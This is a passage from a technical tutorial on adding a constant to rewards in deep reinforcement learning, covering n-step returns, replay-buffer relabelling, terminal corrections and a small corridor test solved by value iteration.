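A shift has to add c to each of the n rewards in an n-step target, which raises the discounted sum by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). For n = 3, γ = 0.99 and c = 1, this is about 2.97. If the episode terminates within the n steps, the discounted constants and the terminal correction add up to c/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. If truncation ends the sequence after m steps, the program should add c(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) and bootstrap with a weight of γᵐ.

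A program that adds c only once to each target adds 1/(1 − 0.99³), or about 33.7, to the value of continuing forever, instead of 100. In an endless task, this added value is the same for every policy. But if the program also adds 100 at termination, ending the episode looks about 66 better than it should compared with continuing.

In July 2025, Stable-Baselines3 added n-step returns for all its algorithms that learn from stored experience. A wrapper that adds the constant to each reward before storage works with this option, because the replay buffer then sums rewards that already include the shift.

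### Changing the constant during training

A wrapper stores the shifted rewards, so if c changes later, the memory will mix rewards with different shifts. Suppose two actions have the same original reward and lead to the same state. If the memory holds samples of the first action mostly from before c rose from 0 to 1, and of the second mostly from afterwards, the second action looks better by about 1. The true difference between two actions in the earlier example was only 0.1. Stable-Baselines3 stores one million transitions by default, so the last of the old rewards disappears only after another million steps.

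A deep Q-learning system should store the original rewards and add the current constant c when it draws a batch. Stable-Baselines3 treats normalisation the same way, storing unnormalised rewards so that old and new transitions get the same scale. Sun and colleagues also describe a shift as relabelling the rewards in the replay memory. With n-step returns, the program must add the discounted sum of c over the steps in the return, not just c.

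Relabelling updates the data but not the network, whose outputs still include the old offset. If c rises by 0.1 at γ = 0.99, all the values should rise by 10. Adding 10 to every output bias, in both the network and its target copy, makes this change at once. With a corrected shift, the learning errors then stay the same, so the agent continues as if the constant had not changed.

### Deciding whether to shift

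Four questions settle most cases:

1. Does any part of the algorithm need non-negative rewards? Deep Q-learning doesn't. If the only reason for the shift is that negative rewards look wrong, leave them alone.
2. Can actions change the length of an episode? If not, a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. If they can, use the terminal correction, which requires γ below 1. With γ = 1, avoid the shift.
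3. Is the aim to change exploration? Then set the starting output biases and leave the rewards as they are. At γ = 0.99, a bias of 1 has the same effect as a corrected shift of −0.01. Training can still wear this optimism away, so a hard exploration task may need a separate bonus.
4. Is the aim more stable learning? If the values share a large offset, centre the rewards, with the terminal correction if the task can end. If the rewards are simply too large or too small, divide them by a running scale or normalise the targets.

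Centering still leaves a large target at the end of an episode. According to De Asis and colleagues, the learned constant b in an episodic task approaches an average of each state's value divided by its discounted remaining length. With a reward of −1 per step, that ratio is −1 in every state. At γ = 0.99, the centered reward would then approach 0 on ordinary steps and −1 + 100 = 99 on the last one. Instead of a penalty on every step, the network would have to learn from a large goal reward that appears once per episode.

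Another option is to make the task continuing, with a fixed penalty for each failure. Adding a constant then leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the task itself is different. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, agents trained this way earned more reward than agents trained on the episodic versions, when both were scored on the continuing tasks. They earned more by resetting more often. A higher penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes raised the total reward. Someone who mainly wants the robot not to fall has to choose the penalty carefully.

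Sometimes the constant is meant to change the task, as with a step penalty that makes a robot finish sooner. It then belongs in the reward without a terminal correction, which would cancel the incentive.

### A cheap test on a small version of the task

Before training a network, one can build a version of the task with a few dozen states and solve it exactly by value iteration, which applies the Bellman optimality equation to every state and action until the Q-values stop changing. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, about 1,150 passes are enough to reduce an error of 100 to 0.001, and a computer can run them quickly on such a small task. One can then repeat the calculation with the shifted rewards and compare the best actions in every state, including ties.

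Suppose a corridor has lava at the left end, a goal at the right end and three squares between them. The agent can move left or right. Lava gives −1, the goal gives 1, both end the episode, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the best actions and their Q-values are:

| Square | No shift | Plain c = 1 | Plain c = −2 | Corrected c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next to the lava | right, 0.81 | right, 10 | left, −3 | right, 10.81 |
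| middle | right, 0.9 | either, 10 | right, −2.9 | right, 10.9 |
| next to the goal | right, 1 | left, 10 | right, −1 | right, 11 |

The plain shift of 1 makes the agent turn away from the goal and walk back and forth forever. The plain shift of −2 makes the agent step into the lava if it starts next to the lava. The corrected shift leaves every best action the same and raises each value by 10. Tests with other constants show that a plain shift is safe here between about −1.06 and 0.11.

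The small version has to use the same discount factor as the real system, because the safe range depends on it. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit in the corridor drops from 0.11 to about 0.01. The small version should also include every way the real task can end, and handle time limits as the training program does. If the shift changes the best actions in the small version, it is unsafe. Even if it doesn't, the full task may contain a longer detour or a quicker failure that the small version lacks, so a plain shift close to the limit is still risky.
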